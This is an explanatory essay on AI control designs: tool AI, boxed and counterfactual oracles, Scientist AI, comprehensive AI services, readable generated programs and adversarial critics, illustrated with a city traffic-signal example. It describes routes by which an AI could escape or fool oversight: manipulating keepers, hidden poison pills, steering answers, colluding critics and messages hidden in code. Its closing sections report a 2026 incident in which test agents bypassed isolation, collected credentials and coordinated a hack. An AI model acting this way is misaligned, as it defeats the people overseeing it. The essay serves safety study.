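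Some parts of a program, however, work like a summary. The generator chooses the comments and variable names, which have no effect when the program runs. A variable called "pedestrian_wait" might hold something else, or the program might calculate it and then ignore it, so a careful reader has to trace what the code does with it. The program's text also doesn't contain the predicted queues that a tool would display, so the engineers need the simulator for those.

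### How checking declines

A person who approves every recommendation without reading it provides no protection. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it through use. An engineer who has approved good timing plans every morning for a year has little reason to study the next one. People also lose the skill to spot mistakes, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation. There is also a financial reason to reduce human checking, since it is often the slowest step.

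The clearest example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the program and contributing mainly by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to the essay, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit, including mouse slips. The players worked hard and badly wanted to win, but their judgement stopped helping because the programs had become better than they were. A tool AI worth having would put its users in the same position.

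None of this measures how quickly checking declines in an ordinary office, nor is it meant to. The essay also mentions signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without properly checking them. Better training or shorter shifts may reverse some of the decline. Still, if the city always follows a tool's advice, the tool is close to being an agent with a short delay, even though nobody has changed its code.

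Route planners show that advice can have large effects without any user giving up control. So many drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze that the services change where traffic goes. People regularly accuse them of making congestion worse in places such as Los Angeles. Each driver checks at most one route, and nobody approves the overall pattern.

Karnofsky's suggestion that people could drop steps of review once they had proved reliable would lead to the same decline, but a planned one, so the city would at least know which checks it had dropped and why. The main check on a written program comes before installation, so it doesn't depend on people staying attentive through a year of uneventful mornings. If the city installed a new version every week, though, reading the program would soon become routine too.

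### Checking each decision or reading one program

In return for accepting a written program's higher deployed autonomy, the city can make decisions faster than people could approve them. Suppose the program makes a decision every 5 seconds at each of the 200 junctions. That is 17,280 decisions a day at each junction and 3,456,000 across the city. If a person took 10 seconds to check each one, a day's decisions would take 9,600 hours to check. The city would need 400 people on duty around the clock, two for each junction, and every approval would arrive after the next decision was due.

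Reading a 500-line program at 200 lines an hour takes 2.5 hours. I assumed both rates for illustration, but the gap is so large that their exact values hardly matter. A reader ten times slower would still finish in 25 hours.

No city would use a tool in this way, because with six plans a day for each junction, the engineers would have 1,200 sets of timings to check.

| What people check | Quantity | Time at the assumed rates |
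|---|---|---|
| Every 5-second decision | 3,456,000 a day | 9,600 hours a day |
| Six timing plans for each junction | 1,200 a day | 3 hours 20 minutes a day |
| The written program | 500 lines, once per version | 2.5 hours per version |

Used sensibly, a tool needs only a few hours of checking a day, and its main drawback is that it reacts slowly. A plan that an engineer approved at seven o'clock can't account for a lorry that breaks down at ten past eight, whereas the program can respond within seconds without human review.

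The 2.5 hours of reading also provide a different kind of assurance. Someone reading the program sees the rule but has to imagine the queues, whereas someone checking a single decision sees the actual queues and the proposed change of lights. Each rule may look sensible even if 200 junctions following it would back traffic up into one another. Simulation might reveal that problem, but 2.5 hours of reading is unlikely to.

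### What the city gives up

An error in the program repeats in every decision it affects. If the program skips any approach with no cars waiting, and a detector under the road gets stuck reporting zero, drivers on that approach would get no green light. The program would repeat the mistake every five seconds until somebody noticed, and the same would happen at any other junction where a detector failed this way. If a faulty rule governed just 1 percent of the city's decisions, it would produce 34,560 bad ones a day. Engineers approving plans make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at the same moment, and a second engineer may catch what the first missed.

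Corrections spread just as widely. Once the engineers find the faulty rule, they can fix it at all 200 junctions by changing a few lines, provided that someone reads the new version as carefully as the old one. With a tool AI, they may have nothing so specific to change and might have to keep watching for the same bad suggestion.

The harm from a repeated error depends on how quickly it builds up. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Knight Capital, a firm that used high-speed trading software. Such firms can't put many people into the process, so when something goes wrong, it can be hard for anyone to understand the problem and step in before losses mount. Traffic jams take minutes to form, so the city has a better chance of stepping in early. One engineer watching the total length of the queues could switch the signals back to a fixed timetable without checking individual decisions.

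The other loss is that nobody is there to step in when something happens that the program's authors didn't foresee. An engineer using a tool has probably heard that a marathon is closing 12 streets on Sunday, and will reject a plan that ignores it. The program has only its detectors and whatever its authors and readers thought to include. They can add a rule that returns a junction to the fixed timetable when its readings fall outside the usual range, which would probably catch a detector that has reported zero since yesterday. But on the morning of the marathon, a closed street would look like any quiet Sunday street, and the program would give a long green to the traffic that crosses it.

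## Confining a system to one question: oracles

An engineer can ask a tool AI anything, see as much of its working as fits on the screen, and leave it running all year. An oracle's builders deliberately give up most of that freedom. They let the capable system affect the world only through its answers, and they try to make each question a self-contained task.

Suppose the city seals its model in a room and asks every evening which timing plan would give the shortest average wait the next morning. This task is episodic, meaning it has a fixed start and end and people judge its success without regard to later tasks. The score depends only on that morning's waits and is final by ten o'clock. After each answer, the engineers delete the running copy and reload the original, so the model can't remember earlier answers or carry out a scheme that needs several of them. Only the plan leaves the room.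 Any extra cameras or authority over the buses that the model gained would arrive too late to affect the score.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, suggests keeping the oracle in a cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker. It favours crude barriers because a capable system might hack an advanced lock using only a blinking light but couldn't break through a wall. Armstrong also argues that an oracle should be easier to specify than a safe agent, because libertarians, communists and religious groups would want an autonomous AI to promote very different things but would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

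The engineers can check the sealed room and the reset, but not the system's goal. Scoring each morning separately determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the result is still a network that nobody can read. Armstrong warns that people can't be sure what such a system has learned from feedback, especially once it moves from training into use.

### Steering people through answers

Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers. *Thinking inside the box* considers how an oracle with a bad goal might use them to get out. It could bribe or blackmail its keepers, pretend to be benevolent, or give useful answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. Yudkowsky informally tested whether a confined AI could talk its way out, playing the AI against people who stood to win $10 if they refused to release him. He persuaded three out of five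 by argument alone. Five games for $10 can't show how a trained guard would respond, but they show that people can give in even when they know exactly what the other side wants.

Armstrong's companion paper adds two less obvious risks. An oracle could design brilliant technology with a hidden "poison pill", or it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off, whatever it does. The second could happen even with a harmless oracle, since after five years of relying on its nightly plans, the city might have no engineers left who could write one.

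The 2012 article also discusses an oracle's incentive to make its future questions easier. If the traffic model earned points for every accurate forecast over a year, it could score higher by recommending a rigid timetable that made the queues regular and easy to forecast, even if drivers waited longer. Scoring each question separately removes that incentive, but an answer can still influence the event it is about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with wide freedom in its wording may choose words that make its prediction come true. People who ask about future risks usually want to act on the warning so that the prediction turns out false.

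Confining an oracle does not prevent its owners from misusing it. A mayor could ask which traffic-signal timings would most delay the districts that voted for an opponent, and an accurate, well-sealed oracle would answer. An installed signal program can't take such a request, although a mayor with access to the AI that writes these programs could order a different one.

Armstrong's companion paper proposes testing a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't know which ones people will check. If 1 in 100 of the oracle's answers were bad, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. But if it gave a single harmful answer in a million, the sample would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, because a false answer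 would succeed only if they all gave the same one.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive to manipulate. They assumed that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would bring about its release. Such an oracle would always give such an answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove its reason to escape, but also its reason to be accurate.

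In their counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everybody. They call this an erasure event, E. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. If F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and I(E) is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

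R = I(E) · S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the answer with the highest expected score is the true expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

Suppose the city asks how many vehicles will cross a bridge between eight and nine tomorrow, and the oracle can add a short note. The true number is equally likely to be 4,000 or 5,000, so the best honest forecast is 4,500. The oracle could also answer 0 and add a false note about a crack in the bridge. If people read the note, the police would close the bridge and the forecast of 0 would be exactly right. The table gives the expected reward for each answer, assuming erasures happen 1 time in 100.

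| Answer | People read every answer, and every answer counts | Only erased answers count |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500, no note | −250,000 | −2,500 |
| 0, with a note about a crack | 0 | −205,000 |

With ordinary scoring, the false alarm gets a perfect score. In the counterfactual design, it gets no reward on mornings when people read it and stay away. On the other mornings nobody sees the note, thousands of vehicles cross as usual, and the forecast of 0 is badly wrong. In general, nobody reads o when E happens, so F doesn't depend on o in those cases. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where the outer E is the expected value. The oracle therefore does best by honestly reporting E(F | E), the value of F it expects if nobody sees its answer. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the random draw or the automatic scorer.

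The answer describes a world without the oracle, which may differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6, with a published prediction of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. An oracle scored on published answers could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because the prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5. The experiment shows that the rule leads to the intended answer, though a network that outputs one number couldn't have produced anything like the note about the bridge.

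The design works better for forecasts than for plans. The city could choose a timing plan itself and ask the oracle what the average wait would be. But if the oracle wrote the plan, the automatic scorer would have to run it on the signals to judge it, so the answer would affect the world even though nobody had read it. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then base its answer on how people will use the second one's reply. The counterfactual oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has erasures only in its planning world, the model of events it uses to work out its answer.

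### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, still has an incentive to escape but cannot give the answer that would free it. People either list the allowed answers, leaving out any that might be dangerous, or allow any message shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm. In the simplest version, the oracle can only answer yes or no.

The city's engineers could write eight timing plans and ask the oracle which is best. To score its choice, they need something to compare it with. For the same problem with research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference. The engineers could likewise run the chosen plan one week and a random plan from the list the next. People can judge the difference subjectively, which allows questions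 that no automatic scorer could handle.

People read these answers, so the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Which bridge will be quietest at eight o'clock is an unsuitable question if the city publishes the answer, because drivers will head for that bridge. Questions are worse if the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because its answer then determines the outcome.

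Short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose people think any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they see the second, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message, and both gain if it works. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend scoring and shutting down the first oracle before starting the next one. Drexler, by contrast, holds that collusion among very capable oracles is fragile and easy to disrupt.

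### Advice that works and advice that people accept

The designs so far change when the oracle earns its reward or what it can say, while Drexler's proposal changes what counts as a good result. It leaves readers' reactions out of the score and counts only what would happen if people followed the advice, which is the same remedy as in the dispute about tool AI.

Say plan A would cut the average wait by 12 seconds but make pedestrians wait longer, so the council has only a 20 percent chance of accepting it. Plan B would cut the wait by 4 seconds and has a 90 percent chance. A system scored on actual results would have an expected score of 2.4 for A and 3.6 for B. If a description of A that left out the pedestrians raised its chance to 80 percent, A's expected score would rise to 9.6, so the system would score higher by misleading the council. Under Drexler's rule, A scores 12 and B scores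 4, however the system describes them. The council can then compare both plans' projected costs, benefits and risks and decide how much it cares about pedestrians.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the projections are right, and if the council stops plan A halfway, the 12 seconds no longer apply. Drexler also expects that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages, since clients may prefer them.

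### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make an oracle's dangerous goal harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building a system with no goal, called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories that explain a body of data, and an inference machine, a neural network that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The network approximates because an exact calculation would usually involve far too many alternatives. For example, it may be easy to say how likely grass is to be wet after rain, but to work out from wet grass whether it rained, the system must also consider snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass.

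Bengio and colleagues accept that a pure predictor also influences the world through its users. A predictor that maximized its long-run accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. They therefore train it on a fixed set of data, give it no reward for anything that happens outside the computer, and have it start afresh with each query. Users can also ask what would happen if the system's output were deleted immediately, much as in the counterfactual oracle. If the imagined situation contradicts the data, however, its probability is zero, and so is the probability of any event within it. The answer is then zero divided by zero, so the system could give any number. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system judge whether an answer is safe to release.

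Bengio and colleagues also argue that hidden goals are unlikely to get into the theories. The system starts by giving longer theories lower probability, so 10 extra bits describing a hidden agenda would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. But enough data can easily offset that penalty. If the extra bits improved the prediction of each of 1,000 records by a hundredth of a bit, the two theories would be equally probable. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda should make predictions worse, because it takes up computation needed elsewhere, but they say the question needs more research. Their argument also concerns the theories, whereas the answers come from a neural network that only approximates them.

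Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The group's main later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues formally that a predictor can honestly forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain people's statements without adopting their goals. Current models, by contrast, learn by imitating people and then from rewards for answers that users approve, according to LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The announcement says that under clearly stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would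 take coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers and nothing in the training encourages that. The argument applies to a real system only if its training meets those conditions.

LawZero's predictor doesn't act. When the wider system has to search or use software, separate, auditable code does this, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this outer code, or scaffold, as the part that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The scaffold resembles a transparent program that consults an opaque model. The 2026 safety argument covers goals that arise within the predictor, and it explicitly doesn't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. The 2025 proposal also openly describes how to do this, by feeding the system's answers and new observations back into its next query.

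Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI agents and block the dangerous ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. It also questions the point of using an untrusted agent if the filter has to be just as intelligent. This is a good objection to pairing the two, but it also gives people a reason to use Scientist AI by itself wherever a forecast is enough, which Bengio and colleagues would welcome.

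### A much longer answer that people can read

An oracle that can answer with a program no longer has a tight limit on bandwidth. A choice among 1,000 allowed answers carries about 10 bits. A program of 300 lines, with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, takes up 300 × 40 × 8 = 96,000 bits. Code is repetitive, but even compressed to a tenth of that size, the program would carry nearly 1,000 times as much information as the choice from the list. Restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers wouldn't help if the engineers asked for the program one bit at a time, because 96,000 answers would add up to the same text.

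A generator that works as an oracle and answers with programs has plenty of room to hide a poison pill. The engineers rely on reading the answer, and they can make this easier by first using ordinary software to delete the comments and replace the variable names. Numbers are harder. Twenty six-digit constants carry about 400 bits, and no reader can say why one of them is 0.173264. Rounding them to two digits cuts this to about 130 bits, and rerunning the program in the simulator shows whether it needed the precision.

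The engineers also depend on their checking software. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) uses the term "domain-specific oracle" for a system that answers questions in only one field, such as mathematics, and warns that a larger AI could exploit flaws in such an oracle to manipulate its user. The city's traffic simulator is an oracle in this limited sense. If the simulator sometimes lets cars pass through one another, the search may well find a program that scores highly for that reason, and reading the program won't reveal the fault.

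### Where a goal would show in a program

An oracle's builders try to prevent persistent goals through scoring and resets. With a program, a reader can look for the goal in the text. The simplified planner below could run one traffic junction, deciding every five seconds which direction gets a green light.

```
HORIZON = 12

def next_green(queues):
    best_plan, best_cost = None, infinity
    for plan in all_plans(["north-south", "east-west"], HORIZON):
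        q, cost = copy(queues), 0
        for direction in plan:
            q = predict(q, direction)
            cost = cost + 5 * sum(q)
        if cost < best_cost:
            best_plan, best_cost = plan, cost
    return best_plan[0]
```

A plan is a list of 12 directions, one for each five-second step of the next minute, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 plans. For each plan, the program predicts the queues step by step and adds up the time vehicles spend waiting. It then carries out only the first step of the plan with the least total waiting time. Like Weng's Ant program, it is an agent in Karnofsky's minimal sense.

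The program's objective is the line that begins "cost =", a sum that covers one minute at one junction. The program applies the same objective all year, but it never weighs this minute against a later one, and it saves nothing when it returns. Its predictions contain only queues, so no plan takes account of the program being switched off next spring. Someone could change the first line to make the program look further ahead, but a reader would see the change. The method would also soon become unworkable, because planning five minutes ahead would mean comparing about 10¹⁸ plans.

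Reading the objective can also reveal an ordinary mistake. One car waiting on a side road adds at most 60 vehicle-seconds to a plan's total delay. If letting it through would delay a busy main road by more than that, the program leaves it at the red light. A minute later the calculation gives the same result, and the driver could be there for an hour. The objective counts how many vehicles are waiting but not how long each has waited. An engineer who notices this can add a rule, such as one that no one waits longer than two minutes.

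A goal is much harder to find in a long program. One file might store each day's total wait, and another might adjust the planner's settings to bring tomorrow's total down. Each is reasonable alone, but together they give the program an objective that carries over from one day to the next and isn't written in either file. In 300 lines, a reader can examine every place where the program saves something. At 200 lines an hour, 300,000 lines would take 1,500 hours to read, and the reader would have to remember what the first file saved when they reached the last.

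Even a short program is hard to check fully if parts of it are learned. Suppose "predict" is a neural network trained on the city's traffic records. The objective, the one-minute limit and the two possible outputs are still in plain text, so the network can only influence which direction gets the green light. A reader can also check whether the code passes anything from one call of the network to the next, the kind of memory that Bengio and colleagues rule out for Scientist AI. But the network could regularly underestimate one street's queue in the rain, and nobody would find that by reading the program.

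If a network also supplied the cost, the text would specify only that the program minimizes the network's output. Armstrong's companion paper describes a trade-off. Training a system to behave safely is much easier than writing down an objective that would make it safe, but checking that a system follows a written objective is much easier than checking what training has produced. With a trained cost, the engineers would again have to test a sample of the program's decisions.

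## Separating development from use: comprehensive AI services

When part of a program is a neural network, engineers learn less from reading it and have to rely on limits and tests. Drexler starts from this difficulty, since he thought it unwise to count on anyone understanding the inner workings of advanced AI systems. In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), he therefore looked for safety in how developers build each system, what information they give it and what task they set it.

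### A translator that knows a great deal

Drexler uses the example of a service that translates written text. Its task ends when it produces the translation. Translating well takes more than vocabulary and grammar. A translator of chemistry textbooks has to understand chemistry, and a translator of novels has to understand why a remark at a funeral is an insult. Drexler accepts that the best translator might have superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering. He sees no danger in the knowledge itself, because the service would use it only to turn one string of characters into another. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a more capable version wouldn't have needed one.

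Google also trained its translation system without needing a formal definition of translation. The tens of millions of sentence pairs it used as examples, the scoring and the limits on computing time defined the task well enough.

Drexler also argues that harder optimization narrows such a system. If developers score translation systems on quality and speed, one that uses computation on anything except the sentence will lose to one that doesn't. He writes that the optimized parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument rules out only behavior that takes a lot of computation and is irrelevant to the task, and Drexler's wording allows that a component may do other unknown things. A translation system that slightly softened every sentence critical of its manufacturer would run as fast as an accurate one, and a general quality score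 might miss the bias.

Building a translator is a separate task from using it. A development service receives a pair of languages and a limit on machine time, produces a translator and stops. Improving the development service is another such task, and none of these systems has to act outside the laboratory. Separating development from use also means that the translator doesn't have to include the system that built it, and that developers can pool the experience of every copy in use, which for self-driving cars could mean millions of miles a day.

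Drexler was responding to people who expected general AI to arrive as an agent that improves itself. He argues that an AI able to do this must already be good at AI development, so its owners could use it for ordinary development work and observe each stage. Customers might still order agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them. Drexler doesn't claim that this would keep the world safe, because services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he expects somebody to do so unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

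His other controls also work on systems that nobody can read. A system can't use information that it never received in training or in use, and nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The city could build a forecasting service that receives only vehicle counts, so it would have no information about councillors or off switches. Drexler also suggests monitoring which other services a system calls on. A service that organises food production has good reason to consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request about making neurotoxins would be a warning sign.

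Withholding information is harder with large language models, because one model trained on a vast range of text can now translate, summarise and write code, and developers narrow it for a job afterwards. The city's forecaster can still be a small network trained only on traffic data, but developers can't limit the generator's training in the same way, because they use it for its broad knowledge.

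### Squeezing out what the product doesn't need

In a section of his report called "Risky AI can help develop safe AI", Drexler also considers what developers could do if they had already reached a dangerous point. He supposes that they are about to build opaque, self-improving systems whose knowledge and goals nobody can describe, and that general intelligence comes in one piece, so nobody can separate out the harmless abilities. He also assumes, in the developers' favour, that they have kept copies of earlier systems and that an ability to learn is different from what a system has already learned.

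The developers first return to an earlier copy, from before the trouble started. This copy could already build better systems, because that is how the later ones came about. The developers repeat the development several times with different architectures, training data and simulated environments to obtain a varied set of systems. They then give these systems the bounded task of building a learning kernel, a compact program that, with computing power, data and some auxiliary software, can produce systems that do a set of demonstration tasks to a required standard. Drexler's list of possible tasks includes translation, robot control, spacecraft design, chemical synthesis and proving theorems. The developers choose the most compact kernel that can manage the whole set.

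Compactness here is a weighted sum. If L is the kernel's length in bits, R is the computation it uses as it grows into working systems, and λ is the weight on computation, then

cost = L + λR

and the lowest cost wins. Drexler gives heavy weight to length and counts computation only to exclude kernels that would take unreasonably long to expand. The invented figures below show why the weight matters. One kernel is plain, while the other contains an extra 400,000 bits of facts about people and places, which save 1,000 hours of machine time because the systems it produces have less to learn.

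| Kernel | Length in bits | Machine hours | Cost if λ = 10 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8,000,000 | 10,000 | 8,100,000 | 18,000,000 |
| With facts about the world | 8,400,000 | 9,000 | 8,490,000 | 17,400,000 |

With a low weight on computation, the plain kernel wins. Above 400 bits per machine hour, the kernel with the facts wins. Drexler assumes a low weight. The systems that grow from the kernel can learn geography from data supplied later, so the kernel doesn't need to contain any. A champion Go program doesn't need to represent the fact that Go is a game, and a kernel that can produce one needs to represent even less. He concludes that strong competition would remove virtually all knowledge of the world from the kernels, and with it any basis for a dangerous plan, even if the systems that wrote them were untrustworthy.

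The argument works well against bulky content, such as an encyclopedia or a model of how people react to lies. But a harmful rule might be short, since it could refer to things that any capable system will learn about later, such as its own computing power. At λ = 10, a hidden rule of 500 bits counts as much as 50 machine hours, so a kernel that contained it and expanded half a percent faster would tie with a kernel that lacked the rule. Drexler would answer that the competing systems are diverse and that a rival without the rule should win by a small margin, but that depends on the search being fine enough to find the rival.

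The shortest kernel might also be just an instruction to copy finished systems from elsewhere on the network. Such an instruction needs only a few hundred bits, and no kernel that develops the systems itself could be that short. The competition therefore works only if the kernels can't access anything outside it. Drexler presents the scheme as an example for developers who have reached "the edge of a cliff", not as a prescription, and thinks that applying the same principles from the start would avoid the cliff.

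### Short programs and readable programs

The learning kernel and the written program both let people benefit from an untrusted system by using only what it produces. Drexler assumes that nobody can read the product, and he relies on it being too small to contain anything dangerous. People can read a written program to check what it contains.

These aims conflict when pushed to the limit. A perfectly compressed text looks like random noise, because a compressor could have removed any pattern that a reader could recognise. Helpful variable names, comments, separate functions and double-checks all make a program longer, so if generators competed only on length, the city would receive signal rules that nobody could understand.

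Well short of that limit, a preference for brevity helps the reader. A penalty on length would discourage a signal program from playing back stored timings for the simulator's test mornings, because that requires a table of traffic counts. *How STVs may make it harder for an AGI to trick us* describes a similar idea. (An STV, or specialized transparent verifiable program, is close to what a transparent artifact is.) A calculator with special circuitry for adding 237 and 418 would be suspicious, because a general adder would do the same job. Software could look through a program for such special cases and try to replace them with more general code. If the general version scores just as well, the engineers keep it, and if it scores worse, they ask why.

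The kernel can cover more jobs than the written program. It can grow into a translator or a vision system, for which no readable program exists, but the resulting systems are opaque networks, and developers still have to limit, test and monitor each one. People can find out what the written program does before using it. For example, a reader of the one-minute traffic planner can spot that it leaves a driver at a side road for an hour, a flaw that could not be found by reasoning about the number of bits.

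### How far to trust the author

Both schemes need a very capable system to do the work. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists problems with tool AI, including that building a safe tool might require another AI that is dangerous. A commenter on *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* raised the same problem with Skalse, asking how people can first check that an opaque general intelligence is safe if it has to write the readable program.

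Skalse answered that in theory they don't have to, as long as they can check what it writes. In practice, he said, it "presumably needs to be reasonably aligned", meaning that it does broadly what its developers intend. He expected this to be much easier than making a powerful independent agent safe, because writing software is a myopic task, which a system can finish without looking beyond it or having persistent preferences. The generator could therefore be much more tool-like than the program it writes.

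Safety depends heavily on how strictly people can check the work. *How STVs may make it harder for an AGI to trick us* considers a superintelligent system that only pretends to be aligned, and gives reasons why asking it for a program is safer than asking it for answers. Someone who asks for one chess move lets the system choose a bad move when it matters. A program has to play well in every position that testers try, including positions the system never saw. If the system is known to be brilliant, badly organised code is a reason to distrust it. The narrower the program, the stranger it is if the system can't prove that the program works as requested.

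The city could use these ideas by withholding its map from the generator. It could ask for rules that control any junction described in a standard file, then fill in the 200 real junctions afterwards. A generator that didn't know where the police station was couldn't easily write a rule that jammed the road outside it. It could still write a trap with a general trigger, such as a pattern of queue lengths that someone could create by parking cars over the detectors. A reader might notice the pattern in a plain rule but would have little chance of finding it in the weights of a small network. *How STVs may make it harder for an AGI to trick us* leaves open whether anyone could rule out such hidden behaviour, since it may not be confined to particular lines of code.

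### Setting AI systems against one another

People who can't check everything themselves will ask other AI systems to help, as Segerie and Gédéon expected for programs of 100 million lines. Those systems might cover for the one that wrote the program. Drexler thinks people can prevent this by choosing the conditions under which the systems work. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems with no shared history, each acts only once and sees little of what the others do, and a single refusal is enough to make the collusion fail.

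For the signal program, the city could ask generators from three developers to propose programs and ask several other systems to find faults in them. No critic would remember earlier programs or know who had written the one it was checking. The engineers would strip out the comments first, because an author could use the code to send a critic a message. A critic that finds a fault can point to the line and give the queue lengths that trigger it, and an engineer can confirm it in the simulator. So nobody has to trust the critics, and one correct report is enough to expose a fault that all the other critics have ignored.

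Using different critics also helps catch honest mistakes. Suppose each critic has a 30 percent chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, five critics will all miss it about 0.2 percent of the time, since 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. Five copies of one model might make the same mistakes, and so all miss it 30 percent of the time.

Another check is to run the three programs side by side and look for disagreements. This is most useful when the question has one right answer, such as the total number of cars that crossed a bridge. Two good traffic-signal programs will often choose different lights, so a disagreement between them would seldom reveal a fault.

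Some people expect that superintelligent systems would work out that others like them exist and would cooperate without communicating. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that critics unlike them exist and that deceiving people would be risky. His 2019 claim that collusion is fragile was a prediction, since nobody then had systems capable of testing it.

### Models under test in July 2026

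In 2026, many AI systems that write programs are themselves agents. Codex wrote Weng's game players without anyone approving each step. OpenAI lets its models edit files and run code on isolated virtual computers during training and testing, and in some settings lets one agent delegate work to others.

That July, models under test at OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The models were taking a difficult test of hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it could measure what the models could do. OpenAI's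 technical report calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

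ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made admissions about their own systems similar to OpenAI's. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* cautions that the main model was in a research setup with limited protections, so the breach doesn't mean that rogue agents are about to take over. That fairly limits what the incident proves about public products, but a generator kept in a laboratory is in much the same position as the main model was.

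### A task that ends and an agent that doesn't stop

Each agent in the test had a single task with a definite end, much like the work that Skalse expected to need no persistent preferences. None had been given a standing goal like the traffic agent's instruction to keep waits low all year. Some nevertheless stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Collecting these is an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, and here it arose from tasks with a definite end.

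OpenAI thinks one cause was that the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on for days because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring made no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing.

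Skalse may well still be right that a system can write software without persistent preferences. But the incident shows that a clear end point doesn't limit a system that is allowed to use a great deal of computation, has many means available and has no acceptable way to stop. Drexler's bounded tasks have limits on cost and time as well as an end point. The agents that drove the incident were using unusually large amounts of reasoning, so a hard limit on effort would probably have prevented some of what happened.

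A city ordering a traffic signal program might ask for an average wait of under 10 seconds when no program could achieve it. The program most likely to score well would then be one that exploits a fault in the simulator. The specification should therefore let the generator report that it found nothing good enough, and the engineers should score that report no worse than a failed attempt.

The developers can also choose a generator that isn't an agent. In the procedure that Bosio and colleagues used, the language model only receives prompts and returns text, while ordinary software runs each draft and writes the next prompt. In this setup, the model can't do some things that Codex can, such as choosing which failure to investigate next. A smaller risk remains, because a draft could contain code that tampers with its own score when the software runs it. The developers can remove most of that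 risk by limiting candidate programs to arithmetic, comparisons and the queue counts they receive.

### What the incident says about collusion

The agents at OpenAI worked under conditions that Drexler would expect to favour collusion. Most ran on the same model, and they could read the same board for days. The attack could also go ahead without the 500 or so agents on the board that took no part in it, so the large number of agents, which Drexler lists as an obstacle to collusion, gave no protection.

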